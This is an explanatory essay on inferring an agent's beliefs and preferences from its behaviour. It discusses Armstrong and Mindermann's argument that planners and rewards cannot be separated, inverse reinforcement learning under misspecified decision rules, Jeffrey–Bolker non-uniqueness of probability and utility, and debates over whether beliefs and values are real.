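Another check is to fix one belief at a series of values, refit everything else each time, and plot how well the model fits. A clear peak means one value fits the data better than the others. If the plot is flat, a range of utility–belief pairs fit about equally well, forming a ridge along the top of the likelihood. The table shows this check for the café, assuming the observer already knows the workers' taste for lunch there without a voucher.

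| Believed chance that a card wins | Value of a voucher that fits Thursday's choices | Café visits on Thursday | Café visits on Friday by workers with a voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.7 | 59% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 59% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 59% | 88% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 59% | 81% |

Thursday's choices produce a perfect ridge, because every row fits them equally well. Friday's choices by workers with a voucher remove the ridge, but they separate some rows better than others. A rate of 95% is easy to tell from 81% with a reasonable number of workers. But if the workers' belief were either 0.1 or 0.25, almost everyone with a voucher would go to the café, and the observer would need thousands of lunches to tell which belief they held.

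The last check uses behaviour from conditions left out of the fitting. Herman and colleagues' second map was a test of this kind, but their traveller had accurate beliefs on both maps. Testing whether a method has found a false belief requires new conditions that correct that belief. Suppose another café is about to close, and this one prints the true odds of one in ten on every card. An observer who concluded that workers believed the odds were one in two will predict that 33% of those without a voucher go there on Thursday, instead of 59%. An observer who had only Thursday's choices and assumed that the workers knew the odds all along will predict no change.

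## When the agent's decision rule is also unknown

An observer who sees an agent walk past coffee to reach tea, with both in plain view, can conclude that it prefers tea only by assuming that it goes for what it prefers. All the methods described so far make some assumption of this kind, usually that the agent maximises expected utility or follows the softmax rule. Without such an assumption, even complete knowledge of the agent's policy does not rule out any preferences.

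### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat an agent's policy as the output of a planner, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner covers the agent's decision rule and any biases and false beliefs. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit the agent if *p*(*R*) is the agent's policy. The observer in their argument knows the whole policy, and so can predict every action, but doesn't know how to divide it into a planner and a reward function.

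For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof simply picks the planner that returns this policy whatever reward function it receives. Some utility function fits any behaviour even if the agent is a perfect maximiser, but once the planner is unknown, *every* utility function does. Here are four of the pairs that fit the tea-drinker:

| Planner | Reward function | What the agent wants |
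|---|---|---|
| Takes the drink with the highest reward | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea |
| Takes the drink with the lowest reward | Tea −1, coffee 0 | To avoid tea, which it always fails to do |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in its policy, 0 for any other | To make exactly these movements |

The choice between these pairs matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose a waiter must bring it tea or coffee, knowing only that it values one at 1 and the other at −1. If the waiter brings tea with probability *x*, the expected loss compared with bringing the right drink is 2(1 − *x*) if the agent prefers tea and 2*x* if it prefers coffee. The larger of these is always at least 1, half the worst possible loss. In 2017 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this result for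 agents that see only a corrupted version of their reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to unknown planners. Whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the maximum.

### The argument from complexity

Choosing the simplest pair of decision rule and utility function may not rule out absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and show that some absurd pairs are almost as simple as any pair can be.

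Start with the simplest pair that fits. A short extra instruction applies the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into a planner that ignores its reward, and pairs it with a reward of zero. Therefore

complexity of the absurd pair ≤ complexity of the simplest pair + *c*

where *c* is the length of the extra instructions. The same construction works for an agent that greedily collects a reward for doing whatever it does, and for one that seeks the lowest reward when everything it does earns −1. The constant *c* is small in ordinary programming languages, though someone could design a strange language in which it was large.

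If a planner and reward function fit the agent's behaviour, so do the opposite planner and the opposite reward function. Reversing the pair also adds almost no complexity, because "minimise" is no longer than "maximise". Simplicity therefore gives no reason to say that the agent seeks tea rather than that it tries and fails to avoid it.

Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't solve it either, since each absurd pair has one very simple part. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that absurd pairs can even meet a requirement that the two parts be about equally complex, because a pair can use one absurd construction in some states and another in the rest, which spreads the complexity across both parts.

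The last step of the argument is the conjecture that the pair people would consider sensible is much more complex than these. A sensible pair has to separate bias from taste in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes the prices people will pay, but a sensible pair must also specify how much of each price is a mistake. People disagree about such judgements and sometimes change their minds, which suggests that the policy doesn't determine them.

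### Why more environments don't help

When the decision rule is known, observing the agent in a second environment can often reveal what the first did not. Amin and Singh's experimenter, for example, could measure an agent's utilities by changing which actions led to which outcomes, but this assumed that the agent acts optimally. If the agent instead always sought the lowest reward, nothing in the experiments would reveal the mistake, and the experimenter would rank the utilities in exactly the reverse order.

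New environments can refute a particular absurd pair. If the tea has always been to the north in the observer's record, "rewards itself for going north" fits that record, and moving the tea will refute it. But the observer can then build another absurd pair that fits the longer record. As environments are added, the record approaches a policy that covers every environment, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has from the start.

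This ambiguity matters less to an observer who only wants to predict the agent. An agent that maximises a reward and one that minimises the negative of that reward behave identically in every environment, so confusing them causes no wrong predictions.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which opposite rewards do lead to different forecasts. Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think, from the cards on the table, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, from his confident play, that he has the better hand. As in the corridor example, both the belief and the utility are reversed. Showing Bob's cards to Alice would distinguish the two explanations, because she would then have the same belief in both cases. However, no information would distinguish a maximiser from an agent with the opposite planner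 and the opposite reward.

### Is the sensible pair more complex?

The conjecture about sensible pairs has a gap. Every absurd pair above contains the agent's policy, and the shortest program for that policy might work by running the sensible planner on the sensible reward function. If so, each absurd pair contains the sensible pair plus a few more instructions, and a search that tries the shortest programs first will find the sensible pair before any absurd one. Showing that human biases are complicated doesn't rule this out, because the policy they produce is complicated too.

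Reviewers for NIPS, the machine-learning conference where *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) appeared, raised a similar objection. One reviewer said the paper hadn't justified its assumption that the sensible pair adds much complexity to the policy, and noted that the proof put no upper limit on its constant, so "among the simplest" might cover an enormous number of pairs. After reading the authors' explanation, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but still thought the result about the helper's loss was not very new. Another reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any human data.

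The best argument for the conjecture is that a sensible pair implies facts about the agent's biases as well as its policy. A program that produces both must be longer than one that produces only the policy, unless some short calculation derives the biases from the policy. Nobody has found such a calculation, despite long efforts to define rationality. This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain their biases in a form nobody has recognised.

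Simplicity may be as good a guide to people's behaviour as it is to physics and still fail to show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument may seem to count equally against preferring simple theories in physics, which has worked well. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and absurd divisions fit that history too, such as "initial conditions" that list every event and a law that merely repeats the list. One difference is that physicists use the laws to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. The policy in their argument already covers what the agent would do in every circumstance, so dividing it into planner and reward adds no predictions.

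It's also possible that the simplest predictor of a person contains no planner or reward function. A good theory of the brain might have dozens of interacting parts, with no obvious way to sort them into wants and mistakes. A forecaster could use such a theory directly, but someone who wanted to know the person's utility function would have to decide which parts to count as wants, and couldn't do that just by searching for the shortest program.

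People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Even weak assumptions rule out many explanations of an agent's behaviour. If the agent usually does better by its own reward than an agent choosing at random, it isn't seeking the opposite of what it wants. If it goes to coffee when someone gives it a reason to want coffee, its planner doesn't ignore rewards. If only the drink matters to it, its reward doesn't come from going north. The remaining hard cases are agents that are mostly sensible but make systematic mistakes.

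### A detour with two explanations

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider only planners with a few human failings. Their agents may have false beliefs, choose noisily, or discount the future hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounting divides the utility of an outcome by 1 + *k* × delay. Unlike the usual exponential discounting, it can reverse a preference as an outcome gets close. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

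They illustrate this with walkers looking for somewhere to eat. Suppose a vegetarian café is worth 18 to Beth and a doughnut is worth 10, and *k* = 1 per minute. The short route passes a doughnut shop after three minutes and reaches the café after four. At her starting point, the café is worth 18/5 = 3.6 and the doughnut 10/4 = 2.5, so she prefers the café. But outside the doughnut shop, the doughnut will be worth 10 and the café only 18/2 = 9. Beth foresees that she would give in, so she takes a six-minute detour to the café instead. At her starting point, reaching the café this way is worth 18/7, or about 2.6, which is still more than the doughnut.

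The detour happens to pass a noodle shop, which is closed. Another walker, Carl, has no trouble with temptation and likes noodles best, then the café, then doughnuts. He thinks the noodle shop is open, walks to it, finds it closed and carries on to the café. His path is the same as Beth's, although hers results from a bias and his from a false belief. News that each hears before setting out would separate them:

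| News | Beth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| The noodle shop is closed | Takes the detour | Takes the short route |
| The doughnut shop is closed | Takes the short route | Takes the detour |

Evans and colleagues used a model based on Bayes' rule to weigh explanations of this kind and compared the results with people's judgements. Forty people saw the detour without knowing what the walker knew or liked, and wrote explanations for it. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model agreed with them on the three leading explanations. Other participants had first seen two trips that suggested the walker liked the café, and learned that the walker knew which places were open. They rated avoiding temptation as the best explanation.

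In another test, a walker ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. An observer who assumed that the walker made only random mistakes would have concluded that the walker preferred doughnuts. The comparison shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but the walkers were invented, so it can't show that either the model or the people were right.

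Systematic mistakes can make an agent's wants easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a state near a hole where a rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth. An optimist risks the fall and heads for the larger prize. This shows which prize is larger, but only if the observer knows that the agent is an optimist.

But some biases are hard to detect. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) inferred what simulated drivers tended to overlook. It recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones better than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The drivers also chose what to attend to by its effect on the drive, and parked cars could matter enough to outweigh the bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users whose bias permanently distorts the conclusions they draw from evidence. It proves that if the distortion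 is fixed, actions alone can't distinguish biased users from unbiased ones, even across different environments. For confirmation bias, where the distortion depends on what the user already believes, a block of interventions with zero reward can distinguish them.

### Learning the planner

A list of biases may leave out the one the agent has, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks, but a reversed planner with reversed rewards would still fit the same behaviour. To exclude that pair, they tried assuming either that the observer knows the rewards in some of the tasks or that the agent is close to optimal. For the second assumption, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted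 the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour.

They tested these methods on 12 kinds of simulated agent in grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some agents were short-sighted, some discounted hyperbolically, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each score is the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred reward function.

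| What the observer does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumes softmax choices | 80% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting near a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network approximated exact planning poorly. When the agent planned perfectly, an exact model of planning scored 98%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least with the networks they had, the loss from this approximation was larger than the gain from learning the biases.

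The method in the last row scored almost nothing on rewards, yet for all six kinds of agent without random noise, it predicted actions most accurately on new grids with the same rewards and different walls. When the agent planned perfectly, this method predicted 72% of actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near a perfect planner. An observer who chose a method by its forecasts would therefore have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted.

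### When the wrong decision rule does little harm

Observers will seldom know an agent's exact decision rule, so it helps to know which mistakes are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count a wrong rule as harmless if it always leads to a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They prove that an observer who assumes a softmax rule meets this standard exactly when the agent takes every action some of the time, and takes the best actions most often. The agent's mistakes needn't follow the softmax formula. (In this version of the rule, the value of an action assumes perfect choices from the next step on.)

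Suppose an agent chooses tea on 60% of days, coffee on 30% and water on 10%. An observer who assumes the softmax rule will infer that the agent likes tea best, then coffee, then water. If the agent prefers water to coffee but often takes coffee out of habit, the observer is still right that the best policy is to take tea. But if the tea runs out, the observer will wrongly expect coffee to be a better substitute than water.

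To be sure of ranking all policies correctly, not just the best ones, an observer who assumes the softmax rule must be right about everything except how noisy the agent is. An observer who assumes the agent chooses perfectly has no margin for error, even if the goal is only to identify the best policies. Systematic biases often break even the weaker condition, that the agent takes the best action more often than any worse one. For example, a walker who prefers the café may still give in to doughnuts on most days.

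Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward, for any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward. If an agent chooses tea 50.1% of the time and the observer records 49.9%, the observer will infer the opposite preference. The proof relies on agents like this one, which are almost indifferent among all their options, so the result is less worrying for agents with strong preferences.

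### Limiting the size of the mistakes

Instead of describing how an agent goes wrong, an observer can assume a limit on how much its mistakes cost. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect agents that share a reward function. For each agent, they keep every reward function under which

best possible expected reward − the agent's expected reward ≤ ε

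where ε is that agent's limit. They then keep only the reward functions that satisfy the limits for all the agents.

Suppose one agent takes tea 70% of the time and loses at most 0.2 from its mistakes. If tea is better than coffee by *d*, the agent loses 0.3*d*, so *d* is at most 0.67. If coffee is better by *d*, it loses 0.7*d*, so *d* is at most 0.29. A second agent takes tea 90% of the time and loses at most 0.05. By the same calculation, tea can be better by at most 0.5 and coffee by at most 0.06. Together, these limits imply that coffee is at best slightly better than tea, without any assumption about why either agent sometimes takes coffee.

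Adding agents can narrow the range but never widen it, and none of them needs to be nearly optimal if their strengths cover enough of the problem. Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, using agents that each knew about only one. When they measured the truly best policy by the inferred reward, its loss fell from 0.39 with one agent to 0.04 with 20. With a standard method based on the softmax rule, the loss stayed at about 0.55 because the method treated the agents' frequent detours as evidence of what they wanted. The new method didn't require knowing whether an agent missed a shortcut through ignorance or poor planning.

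The observer does need to know the limits. When they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward function without causing a contradiction, because a reward function that values everything equally makes every policy optimal and so satisfies every limit.

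## Agents whose beliefs and utility do not come apart

An observer who assumes a limit on how much utility an agent loses through its mistakes still assumes that the agent has a utility function. That assumption may be wrong, since some behaviour may come from a process with neither beliefs nor a utility function. Even when an agent has both, what it wants can affect what it believes. A perfectly consistent agent's preferences can also fail to determine its beliefs and utility uniquely, as Jeffrey and Bolker found when they studied preferences between propositions instead of bets.

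### Preferences between pieces of news

Savage's theory requires preferences among all possible acts, including, in an example from *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, an act that brings nuclear war if it rains. Jeffrey's theory, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), requires less. His agent ranks propositions (statements that may be true or false) by how much it would welcome learning that each is true. Acts such as "I take the umbrella" are propositions too, and the agent needn't rank anything it considers impossible.

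The utility of a proposition X is an average over the ways it could be true:

V(X) = sum over the ways X could be true of P(way, given X) × V(way)

Suppose Erin has applied for a job. She thinks an offer and a rejection equally likely and assigns them utilities of 1 and −1, so before she hears, her prospects are worth 0. In 1966 Bolker gave conditions under which some P and V fit an agent's whole ranking. But if P and V fit, so do

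P′(X) = P(X) × [*c*V(X) + *d*]

V′(X) = [*a*V(X) + *b*] / [*c*V(X) + *d*]

Probabilities can't be negative, so *c*V(X) + *d* has to be positive for every proposition. It also has to equal 1 for a proposition that is certain, or the new probabilities wouldn't add up to 1. *ad* − *bc* has to be positive to keep the preferences in the same order.

The new pair satisfies Jeffrey's formula because P′(X) × V′(X) = P(X) × [*a*V(X) + *b*]. If X and Y can't both be true, the probability of "X or Y" is the sum of their probabilities, and P × V adds up in the same way. P′ and P′ × V′ therefore add up too, so V′ is an average weighted by P′, as the formula requires.

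For Erin, let *c* = 0.5, *a* = *d* = 1 and *b* = 0.

| | Offer | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Original utility | 1 | −1 |
| New probability | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| New utility | 2/3 | −2 |

Her prospects are still worth 0, and she still prefers an offer to her present prospects and her present prospects to a rejection. (Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, also multiplies the new utilities by 1 + *c*, which makes them 1 and −3 but changes only the unit.) But the table now describes a cautious optimist, who thinks an offer is likely but would mind a rejection three times as much as she would enjoy an offer.

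Erin's preferences may not even show which result she expects. If she had assigned probability 0.4 and utility 1 to an offer, and probability 0.6 and utility −2/3 to a rejection, the same change would have swapped the two probabilities. Her response to news can't tell the two descriptions apart, because they stay equivalent under Bayes' rule, as they did for Ada and Ben when money was worth more to Ben in the rain.

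### How far the ambiguity goes

Once we fix the zero and unit of utility, only *c* can vary, and the agent's strongest preferences limit its range. If we set the utility of a certainty to 0, then *d* = 1, and 1 + *c*V(X) must be positive for every X. With utilities between −1 and 1, *c* can be anything between −1 and 1, so Erin's probability of an offer could be anything between 0 and 1.

Suppose Erin also cares about outcomes up to a hundred times as good or bad as the job decision, such as the recovery or death of her child. Her utilities then run from −100 to 100, *c* must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and her probability of an offer must lie between 0.495 and 0.505. This leaves little ambiguity about the job but a lot about the extreme outcomes.

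If utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, *c* must be 0 and the probabilities are unique. Joyce argues that no reasonable agent has unlimited preferences, since they lead to paradoxes in which it would give up anything for a tiny chance of something better. However, an observer interested in everyday beliefs doesn't need unlimited preferences, as long as the agent cares much more about some other things.

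Knowing one of the agent's beliefs also removes the ambiguity, if the belief concerns something the agent cares about. Suppose the employer announces that it will toss a fair coin to decide whether to hire Erin, and she believes it. If she is even-handed, her prospects are still worth 0. If she is the cautious optimist, they fall to 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2/3, and she would give up something to avoid the toss. The test works only if she believes the announcement, and her earlier preferences can't guarantee that she will.

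### Adding beliefs or conditionals

Joyce doesn't think the ambiguity counts against Jeffrey's theory. He thinks rival theories get unique probabilities by "mostly smoke and mirrors", because they require the agent to rank prospects that make no sense. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) describes one such theory, which requires an act so good or bad in the right circumstances that someone would rather perform it as an asteroid destroys all life than during a thousand years of peace.

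Joyce also denies that preferences should determine beliefs, because a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely. He therefore adds a separate ranking of propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are, with its own axioms. He proves that this ranking and the agent's preference ranking together determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. So an observer has to ask the agent about its beliefs or find other evidence of them.

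Richard Bradley's solution uses only preferences, but over a larger set of propositions that includes conditionals such as "if it rains, the match is off" (*A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, 1998). A consistent ranking of these propositions determines the agent's probabilities uniquely. The theorem is less useful to someone who only watches an agent act, because ordinary choices seldom reveal how it ranks conditionals.

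### Arrows and rotations

Abram Demski's essay *Probability is real and value is complex* describes the ambiguity geometrically. It represents each proposition as an arrow that extends P to the right and P × V upwards. If X and Y can't both be true, the arrow for "X or Y" is the sum of their arrows. An arrow with a greater slope represents a more welcome proposition. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle preserves the order of their slopes, as long as they all still point to the right.

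In Demski's example, a traveller can take a left or a right path. In Left World the left path leads to a golden city and the right one to bandits. In Right World the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left one to a swamp. The traveller thinks all four combinations equally likely. Here they are before and after a rotation of 30 degrees, with the new probabilities scaled to add up to 1:

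| | Original probability | Original utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.7 |
| Right path in Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.3 |
| Left path in Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Right path in Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.5 |

The left path is better both before the rotation (0.25 against −0.25) and after it (0.97 against 0.29). Demski concludes that we can think of an agent as having an expected value for everything without having a utility function. He argues that people find it fairly easy to compare events but almost impossible to compare complete descriptions of the world, which is what a utility function does.

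The rotated probabilities are odd, though, because the traveller now gives Left World a probability of 0.25 if they go left and 0.69 if they go right, as if the choice of path affected where the city was. A reader commenting on the essay suggests requiring the traveller's choice to be independent of the world, which in this example leaves only *c* = 0 and so makes the original probabilities unique. Demski accepts the correlation as a consequence of the theory and thinks that excluding it with axioms like Savage's is cheating. An observer can often justify excluding it, because few travellers think that their choice of path affects where a city is.

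Another commenter objects that beliefs can have their own standards of consistency, prior to what the agent wants. This is close to Joyce's position, and it suits an observer who has evidence about the agent's beliefs besides its choices.

### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

So far Erin's optimism has been just one way to describe her preferences. But she might actually be optimistic because expecting an offer is pleasant. In 2005 the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker modelled people whose beliefs balance the pleasure of looking forward to something good against the harm from decisions based on false hopes.

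Suppose Erin's true chance of an offer is 0.5. Believing that it is *q* gives her a pleasure of 0.2*q*, but she also plans her spending on this belief, and bad planning costs her *k* × (*q* − 0.5)². Her total is highest when

*q* = 0.5 + 0.1/*k*

With *k* = 1, she believes her chance is 0.6. Some optimism always makes her better off in this model, because the pleasure grows in proportion to the error, while the loss grows with the square of the error and so is tiny when the error is small.

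We can detect a belief of this kind by raising the stakes without giving the agent new evidence. If planning mistakes do ten times as much harm, Erin's belief falls to 0.51. An agent whose beliefs depend only on evidence would not change them. Beliefs may also change because people think harder when more is at stake, but then pessimists should become more accurate too, whereas in this model higher stakes reduce only excessive optimism.

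Paying Erin for an accurate forecast would raise the cost of error in the same way. The payment could make her belief more accurate and so hide the optimism that guides her when nobody is paying. An observer can still predict her behaviour from a fixed utility function and her evidence, but has to work out her belief again whenever the stakes or the pleasure change.

### Preferences written as probabilities

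Active inference, in which an agent values information for its own sake, mixes the two parts in its notation. It describes what an agent wants by a probability distribution over what the agent will observe, with high probabilities for the observations it prefers. A tea-lover who assigns a utility of 1 to tea and 0 to coffee has preferred probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, since these are in proportion to exp(1) and exp(0). In the usual version, the agent chooses the action with the highest

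expected log of the preferred probability of what it will observe + expected information gain

The 0.73 is a preferred probability, not a belief in the sense used so far, because a tea-lover who can see that there is only coffee doesn't expect tea. The logarithms of the preferred probabilities equal the utilities plus a constant, so the difference in behaviour comes from the second term.

Suppose a fair coin is under a cup, and the way it landed affects nothing else. Looking at it provides log 2 units of information, or about 0.69, so the tea-lover will give up as much as 0.69 in utility to look. For a coin known to land heads 90% of the time, the limit is 0.33. The standard agent, which values information only for its use, would give up nothing in either case. These limits also give the unit of utility a meaning. Doubling all the utilities would make the tea-lover half as willing to give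 up tea for information, but would leave the standard agent's choices unchanged.

An ordinary utility function that includes curiosity could produce the same prices. The prices can therefore show that an agent values information for its own sake, but not that it stores its preferences as probabilities.

Beliefs and utility mix more deeply if the agent updates its preferred probabilities from experience, as it would update a belief. Suppose it treats 0.73 and 0.27 as the record of 73 teas and 27 coffees, and adds each new drink to the total. After 47 coffees in a row, coffee has the higher count, and the agent comes to prefer it. An experimenter can test for this by serving the agent only coffee for two months, then putting both drinks in plain view. An agent with a fixed preference for tea will take the tea, unless it learned something new about coffee from drinking it.

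### When an agent's concepts change

An agent may come to think that the list of outcomes in its utility function was wrong. In 1863 the mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the stone people called jade was two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a collector had given jade a utility of 1 and every other stone 0. These utilities don't show whether the collector would now want both minerals or only one. The collector's past behaviour doesn't show this either if nobody had ever offered a choice between the two as different minerals.

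*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, calls this kind of discovery an ontological crisis. In 2011, Peter de Blanc proposed a way for artificial agents to handle one. The agent looks for a mapping between its old states and its new ones that best preserves the effects of its actions, then uses it to assign the old utilities to the new states. If the collector only carves and polishes stones, and both minerals respond alike, the mapping gives both a utility of 1. But jadeite is slightly harder, so the match would be less exact for a collector who also scratches stones to test them.

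A change of concepts can be hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. The collector may have always cared about hardness and only just learned which stones are hard. If the agent is a computer program, the observer can run several copies and tell them the hardness and rarity of each mineral in different orders. If the copies then have the same information but prefer different minerals, the old utility function didn't determine which minerals to prefer. A forecast based on that function should then include every way of extending it to the new concepts.

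### The case against fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker, who trace changes in behaviour to prices, skills and information, would look for something the collector had always wanted, such as beauty or prestige. In their account of the music-lover, practice makes each hour of listening more rewarding. This can be tested when the only concert hall in town is about to close. Practice then has less future value, so a listener who foresees the closure has less reason to go to concerts now. Someone whose taste for music has simply grown has no such reason to cut back.

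Such tests are necessary because an observer can't see the skill directly. If any change in behaviour could be put down to an unseen change in skill, the theory would fit whatever people did. In some cases, the person's values may have changed instead. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to agents who refine their values as well as their beliefs. It proves that such refinement has a value to the agent similar to the value of information, and that when two people in conflict both refine their values, both can often gain. For example, two cooks who fight over an orange may find on reflection that one wants only the juice and the other only the peel.

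When an agent's behaviour changes, it can be hard to decide whether its beliefs or its values have changed. In an online discussion of Wei Dai's essay *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, one reader argued that a dog punished for barking comes to value barking less. Another replied that the dog values freedom from pain as much as before and has learned that barking leads to pain. A third pointed out that the punishment may just weaken the connections in the dog's brain that lead to barking, which is not clearly a change in either beliefs or values.

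The discussion didn't offer a test, but one is possible. Suppose the dog has learned from other situations that its owner can't punish it from behind a fence, and the owner now goes behind the fence. If punishment changed only what the dog expects, it should bark again straight away. If it doesn't, either it still expects punishment or something other than its expectations has changed.

Some behaviour doesn't fit a fixed utility for money even over a single afternoon. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Rejecting Representationalism*, observe that many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295, though the drive and the $10 saving are the same. We could add a love of bargains to the utility function, but, as with Ulysses, such redescription can make the theory fit any behaviour.

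A taste that changes over ten years has little effect on the accuracy of a forecast for next week. But the event whose effects we want to predict, such as becoming a parent, may itself change a person's tastes, and forecasting over a shorter period will not avoid that problem.

### Whether the parts are real

Meacham and Weisberg compare an agent that merely fits the two-part model of belief and utility to a bank machine described as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, acquires the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences. Applying Savage's theorem to those preferences would still give Holmes's old beliefs and utilities, although he no longer has them.

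The philosopher Lyle Zynda made a related point in 2000 by changing the decision rule, as Armstrong and Mindermann later did with their planners. Take the walker who gives rain a probability of 0.2, and replace each probability *p* with a degree of belief of 9*p* + 1. The walker now believes in rain to degree 2.8 and in dry weather to degree 8.2. Suppose the walker chooses the act with the highest

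sum over states of [degree of belief × utility − utility]

Going without the umbrella scores 8.2 × 10 − 10 = 72. Taking it scores (2.8 × 7 − 7) + (8.2 × 7 − 7) = 63. These scores are nine times the expected utilities of 8 and 7. The same holds for every other act, so the walker's choices never change.

The value 2.8 could be read as 0.2 on another scale, like a temperature converted to Fahrenheit. But Edward Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* also describes a belief function that changes the scale nonlinearly, so that 0.2 becomes about 0.1 and 0.8 becomes about 0.7. With a suitable decision rule, an agent with this belief function also has the same preferences, although its degrees of belief in rain and dry weather no longer add up to 1.

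Defenders of the standard description can argue that it best explains the agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* takes this view of an agent that satisfies the axioms. Zynda suggested that facts about belief that don't depend on preference could rule out the alternatives, and the Encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that this approach requires saying what those facts are. Meacham and Weisberg's strongest evidence against the standard description is that people often violate the axioms and that other theories of choice predict their behaviour better. This is a good reason to doubt that people maximise expected utility, but they may still have beliefs and desires that combine in some other way.

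The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that an agent has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He denied that the agent must contain a separate item for each belief or desire. He gave the example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was accurate and useful for predicting the program's moves, although the program contained no explicit rule to that effect. For Dennett, the pattern in its play was enough to make the description true. Meacham and Weisberg's bank machine is not a counterexample to this view if treating it as a hard-working teller leads to false predictions, such as that it will want a holiday.

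The disagreement matters when someone changes the agent's internal workings. An engineer who wanted the chess program to hold its queen back would find no rule to delete, though an opponent could prepare for it to bring its queen out early without knowing how the program worked.

### Why have two parts?

Wei Dai asks why human preferences are divided into beliefs and values at all, given that the same preferences can be divided in many ways. He thinks the division could be an accident of human evolution that other minds need not share, but he doesn't claim this is likely.

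He also tentatively answers that the division saves work. Demski's arrows have two coordinates, P and P × V, and news can change both. An agent that stores P and V separately needs to update only P, as long as V covers fully specified outcomes. Schwarz explains why that condition matters in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. The utility of "an offer or a rejection" rises when an offer becomes more likely, but the utility of an outcome described in every detail that matters doesn't depend on beliefs.

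Dai also suggests that the division helps people communicate. If people start from similar beliefs and differ mainly in what they want, one can tell another what they have concluded without going through all the evidence, and the listener can use the information for different purposes. A reader objected that most people don't distinguish so precisely between beliefs and values, but these explanations don't require them to, because even a rough division would save some work.

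This suggests a way to test whether the two-part model suits an agent. If the agent's beliefs are separate from its goals, what it learns while pursuing one goal should help it pursue another. Suppose the tea and coffee in the corridor change places, and the agent finds this out while looking for tea. When it later has a reason to want coffee, it will go straight to the right door if it has updated a belief about where the drinks are, but to the wrong one if it has only learned a new habit for finding tea.

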